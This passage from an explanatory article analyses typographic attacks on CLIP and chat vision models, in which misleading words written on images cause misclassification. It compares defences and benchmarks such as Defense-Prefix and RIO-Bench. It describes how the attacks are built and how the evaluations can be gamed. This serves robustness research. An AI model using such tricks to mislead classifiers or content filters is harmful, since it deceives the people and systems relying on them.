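If the list includes "an apple with a note that says iPod" and CLIP scores it highest, Shah and Branwen would take this as a sign that the model represents the scene correctly. But a model that only matched the words "apple" and "iPod", without representing how they are related, would also prefer the longer caption.

The simplified model of a labelled object from the discussion of image search makes this easy to check. Let $o$ be the direction for apples and $w$ the direction for iPods, at right angles to each other, and let the photograph's embedding be $x=\alpha o+\beta w$ with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.8$. Suppose the text encoder ignores word order and small words, so that any caption with both nouns gets the embedding $(o+w)/\sqrt{2}$. Its cosine similarity with the photograph is then

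$$\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\sqrt{2}}=\frac{1.4}{1.414}=0.99$$

The table compares this with the other candidates. Real cosines are much lower, but only their order matters here.

| Candidate | Apple with "iPod" note | Bare apple |
|---|---|---|
| "apple" | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| "iPod" | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| "an apple with a note that says iPod" | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| "an iPod with a note that says apple" | 0.99 | 0.71 |

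The longer caption scores higher than either single word when the weaker part of the embedding is more than about 41% as strong as the stronger part. The word-matching model also passes a basic check, giving plain "apple" the highest score for the apple without a note. It fails only when the list includes the last caption, which reverses the roles of the two things and gets exactly the same score.

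A fair test would therefore use pairs of photographs, such as an apple labelled "iPod" and an iPod labelled "apple", with both long captions as candidates. A model that only matches words has no basis for choosing different captions for the two photographs, so if it favours one caption, it will choose it both times and get one photograph wrong. Only a model that represents which object is named on the label and which is pictured could reliably get both right.

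Experiments on related questions suggest that CLIP is poor at this. In Arias and colleagues' tests with coloured words, CLIP gave the background colour about equally often whether the sentences described the colour of the letters or of the background, so it evidently hardly connected each colour with the thing that had it. Lemesle and colleagues' sentences about the picture behind the word had only a modest effect, as did Qraitem and colleagues' prompts of the form "a photo of a dog with cat written on it". None of these experiments is the paired test, and a newer contrastive model might do better, but the results make it risky to treat a correct answer to a longer caption as evidence that the model knows the whole scene.

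Richer captions are also awkward to use, because someone has to guess the word on the note before writing the caption. Pairing each of 100 objects with its 99 wrong labels would require 9,900 extra captions.

### A learned prefix

Azuma and Matsui found a way to change the candidate captions without naming the attack word. Their method, Defense-Prefix, puts an artificial word, written [DP], directly before every class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". The text encoder turns each word of a caption into a vector before processing the caption, and Azuma and Matsui trained the vector for [DP] while leaving both encoders unchanged.

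They used pairs of pictures from ImageNet-100, each consisting of an ordinary picture $x$ and a copy $\bar{x}$ with a wrong class name on it. If $P$ stands for CLIP's probabilities with ordinary captions and $P_{\text{DP}}$ for its probabilities with the prefix, the loss for one pair is

$$L=-\log P_{\text{DP}}(y\mid\bar{x})+\lambda\sum_k P(k\mid x)\log\frac{P(k\mid x)}{P_{\text{DP}}(k\mid x)}$$

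where $y$ is the correct class. The first term is small when the model names the object despite the added word. The second is zero when the prefix leaves the answers for the ordinary picture unchanged, so it keeps "[DP] dog" from drifting away from the meaning of "dog". The weight $\lambda$ was 3.

| Pictures | Ordinary captions | With the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary datasets | 61.6% | 60.9% |
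| The same pictures with synthetic attacks | 34.6% | 44.2% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs | 43.3% | 71.9% |
| PAINT photographs | 50.0% | 63.6% |
| RTA-100 | 47.2% | 58.0% |

Azuma and Matsui report an average gain of 17.7 percentage points on photographed attacks. That average weights the three datasets equally, although RTA-100 has far more photographs than the other two combined. Across all the photographs, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 60.3%, a gain of about 13 points. On the synthetic attacks, the prefix recovered a little over a third of the accuracy lost to the added words.

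Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one point on average. It rose slightly on ImageNet but fell by about four points on pictures of textures and by 2.5 on flowers. Removing the second term of the loss function lowered the average from 61.6% to 55.4%. The prefix raised average accuracy on the photographs to 64.5% when it came before the class name, but to only 55.7% when it came at the end of the sentence.

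As a control, Azuma and Matsui also trained a prefix using only the second term, so it was not trained to counteract misleading words. Average accuracy on the photographs still rose from 46.8% to 51.2%. They consider this similar to the original score, but it means up to a quarter of the full method's gain could have come from adding almost any harmless extra word.

Even so, the prefix is better evidence for Shah's original suggestion than the longer captions. Every candidate gets the same prefix and none gains the attack word, so the word-matching explanation doesn't apply. If CLIP now correctly classifies a mug that it used to classify as a pen, the unchanged image embedding must already have contained the information needed to identify the mug, as with the similar defence in Joseph and colleagues' tests.

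This result only requires the embedding to contain evidence of a pictured mug that differs in some way from evidence of a written word. It doesn't show that the embedding represents the word "pen" as being on a tag attached to a mug. Even with the prefix, CLIP missed the object in 42% of the RTA-100 photographs. In those cases, the embedding may have lost the information about the object, or a single prefix may have been too simple to recover it.

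The prefix also helps in object detection. RegionCLIP, a detector built on CLIP, picks out regions of a picture and compares each with a list of names. Azuma and Matsui gave it the correct regions and wrote wrong names in them. The detector's score on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, fell from 65.5 to 25.0, and a prefix raised it to 41.0. The prefix helped less when the detector had to find the regions itself, raising the score from 11.0 to 14.4. An operator with a large collection of stored image embeddings could add such a prefix to new queries without recomputing the embeddings, which is impossible with a defence that changes the image encoder.

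### How much weight does a label deserve?

Ignoring writing altogether would be a poor general rule, because a label is often good evidence of what something is. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine that evidence with appearance. For an apple and an iPod, it says that

$$\frac{P(\text{apple}\mid\text{picture})}{P(\text{iPod}\mid\text{picture})}=\frac{P(\text{apple})}{P(\text{iPod})}\times\frac{P(\text{appearance}\mid\text{apple})}{P(\text{appearance}\mid\text{iPod})}\times\frac{P(\text{label}\mid\text{apple})}{P(\text{label}\mid\text{iPod})}$$

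The first fraction on the right is the odds before looking at the picture, and the other two are the strength of each kind of evidence. Multiplying them assumes that, among pictures of the same object, the label is unrelated to how the object looks. With invented numbers and even odds at the start, the rule gives these results:

| Picture | Appearance favours | Label favours | Combined odds |
|---|---|---|---|
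| Apple in plain view, "iPod" label | apple, 10,000 to 1 | iPod, 100 to 1 | apple, 100 to 1 |
| Blurred round shape, "iPod" label | apple, 100 to 1 | iPod, 100 to 1 | even |
| Closed box, "iPod" label | neither | iPod, 100 to 1 | iPod, 100 to 1 |

The label has the same weight in all three rows. It decides the answer for the closed box, where there is no other evidence, but is outweighed by the visible apple. A model that followed this rule wouldn't have to first decide whether to read or ignore the label. On this view, the error with the labelled apple is giving the label too much weight, and reading it is harmless in itself.

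In AutoGluon's run on OpenAI's photographs, the note shifted the odds by a factor of about 32,000. Whether that is too much depends on how often labels are wrong. If 20% of iPod pictures and 0.2% of apple pictures show the word "iPod", the label should shift the odds by a factor of 100. If only one apple picture in 160,000 shows it, the factor should be 32,000. These frequencies are invented too, but one in 160,000 may be no worse a guess than 0.2% for pictures on the web, where few people have a reason to write "iPod" on an apple. CLIP's weighting could be reasonable for the pictures it was trained on and badly wrong for pictures in which someone is trying to mislead it.

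In the first of Fort's experiments, every sticker gave the correct class, so a model could have relied on the stickers completely. In RTA-100, the tag always names something other than the object it is attached to, so a model that knew this could rule out whatever the tag named. Neither test set can therefore show whether a model gives labels the right weight when some are correct and others aren't.

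### Scoring both reading and ignoring

A model that ignored all writing would do very well on RTA-100 but could not read a road sign. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduces RIO-Bench, a test designed to catch this failure. It asks two kinds of question about the same scene. One asks which of four objects is present, and the other requires reading text in the picture. Each comes with the original picture and with versions to which software has added misleading text.

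The researchers started from TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, because people had also labelled the objects in its pictures. The validation set has 3,166 images. For the object questions, the added word is always one of the three wrong options. In the "hard" version, it comes from the same category as the correct answer, and in the "easy" version it is only distantly related. For the text questions, a language model generated a plausible but wrong answer, such as "go" where the picture says "stop". They placed it well away from the relevant text, since closer placement could have confused people too.

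RIO-Bench tests chat models, which receive the question along with the picture. Some of them, such as LLaVA, use a CLIP encoder. Waseda and colleagues compared unmodified models with two fine-tuned versions. They trained one version only on object questions with misleading words, and the other on a mixture of misleading object and text questions. The table gives scores in per cent, averaged over the levels of difficulty:

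| Model | Training | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 93.5 | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| | objects only | 97.6 | 98.1 | 30.3 | 22.6 |
| | mixture | 97.4 | 97.9 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | none | 92.5 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| | objects only | 96.8 | 97.6 | 15.3 | 12.0 |
| | mixture | 97.2 | 97.0 | 53.2 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
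| | objects only | 98.4 | 99.0 | 80.9 | 72.8 |
| | mixture | 98.0 | 98.5 | 84.3 | 85.3 |

An ordinary robustness test would cover only the two object columns, where the "objects only" models look excellent. In the text columns, however, the larger LLaVA model lost almost three quarters of its score on clean questions, while Qwen2.5-VL lost much less. Models trained on the mixture kept most or all of their reading ability and resisted the misleading words about as well as the "objects only" models.

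For four of the six models that Waseda and colleagues trained on the mixture, accuracy on the object questions was 1.2 to 1.5 points higher with the hard misleading word than on the clean picture. A model that ignored the word would score the same on both, so the word must have helped. This is a reason to doubt that the models in the "mixture" rows have learned when to read.

The likely reason is that the added word is never the right answer. A model can learn to rule out whichever option is written on the picture, which leaves three options instead of four. This helps most when the word names the closest competitor, as it does in the hard version. The text questions may allow a similar trick. If the answer to a question is "yes", the added text could be "no", and a model that has learned to rule out added text can infer that the answer is "yes". Waseda and colleagues could test for this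 by adding the correct name to some of the pictures. A model that relied on the trick would then avoid the right answer.

RIO-Bench also has no counterpart to the closed box. In every object question, the object is visible and the added word is wrong, so the best policy is never to trust that word. The benchmark usefully measures whether a model can switch between two kinds of question, but not whether it weighs a label sensibly when appearance and writing are both relevant to the same question.

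CLIP's tendency to read labels may also have slightly affected which answers count as correct. Many pictures contain several labelled objects, and Waseda and colleagues used CLIP's similarity scores to help choose the correct one. The choice was limited to objects that people had confirmed or listed for the picture, but the set is full of writing, and CLIP may have favoured objects whose names appear in the picture.

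For open-ended object questions, the score is the answer's similarity to the correct class minus its similarity to the attack word. A model that answered "an apple and a note that says iPod" would probably lose credit for the second half, although the whole answer describes what Shah thought CLIP might "know" about the labelled apple. The penalty follows from the instructions, which ask only for object names, and the same answer would deserve full marks under different instructions.

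### Giving the encoder the question

Waseda and colleagues also tested which part of a chat model needs fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuning only the vision encoder on the mixture left accuracy on attacked object questions at 62.3%, slightly below the original 65.9%. Fine-tuning only the language model raised it to 98.5% without harming reading under attack. This makes sense because the language model receives the question and can use it to select the relevant information. An encoder that produces the same output for every question can at best preserve both the object and the writing for a later component to select from.

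After encoding an image, a contrastive model only compares the embedding with the candidate labels. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) instead gives the image encoder an instruction in words along with the picture. In two tests, the researchers used pictures of one ImageNet class with the name of another written on them. They report that the instruction could make the embedding represent either the object or the text, and that an instruction to ignore the text made the model harder to mislead.

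The reading test and the test of robustness to typographic attacks score the same behaviour in opposite ways. For the apple labelled "iPod", "iPod" would be the only right answer in the reading test but a wrong answer in the robustness test. A model that always names the object therefore scores 0% in the reading test, and one that always follows the text scores 0% in the robustness test.

If the embedding depends on the question, a search engine can't compute one embedding per picture and reuse it for every later query. Azuma and Matsui's prefix allows that reuse, but it supports only a single standing instruction, roughly "name the object". A system that also had to find pictures by their text could add the prefix to captions when searching for objects and leave it out when searching for written words.

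### What a task has to specify

Whether an answer is an error depends on the question. "Which object is in the picture?", "What does the writing say?" and "Which caption would people put under this?" can have three different right answers for an apple labelled "iPod". The usual template, "a photo of a ...", comes closest to the first question, which is a good reason to count "iPod" as wrong in most published tests. But contrastive training is closer to the third, so answering "iPod" isn't a failure to do what the model was trained for.

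The candidate captions also have to fit the question. If the user cares about labels, the list needs captions that mention them, along with versions that swap the object and the label, to check that the model isn't just matching words regardless of order. If all the candidates could be wrong, the system needs a way to reject every one, which the softmax doesn't provide.

How much a model should rely on labels depends on the pictures it will be given. In a warehouse where nearly every box is labeled correctly, the model should rely on them. Designers of a content filter, however, have to expect people to write whatever gets a picture through. The same model can give labels the right weight in one setting and the wrong weight in the other, so its accuracy on a test set where every label is wrong doesn't show whether it is fit for the warehouse.

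The severity of each possible mistake also matters, because the most probable answer isn't always the best one to act on. Suppose a household robot finds a drinking bottle with "bleach" written on it and, given both the bottle's appearance and the label, water is 100 times as likely as bleach. If serving bleach is a thousand times as bad as pouring away good water, the robot should pour it away. If the bottle did hold water, a test that scored only the name of the contents would mark "bleach" as an error, even though acting on the label was the right decision.
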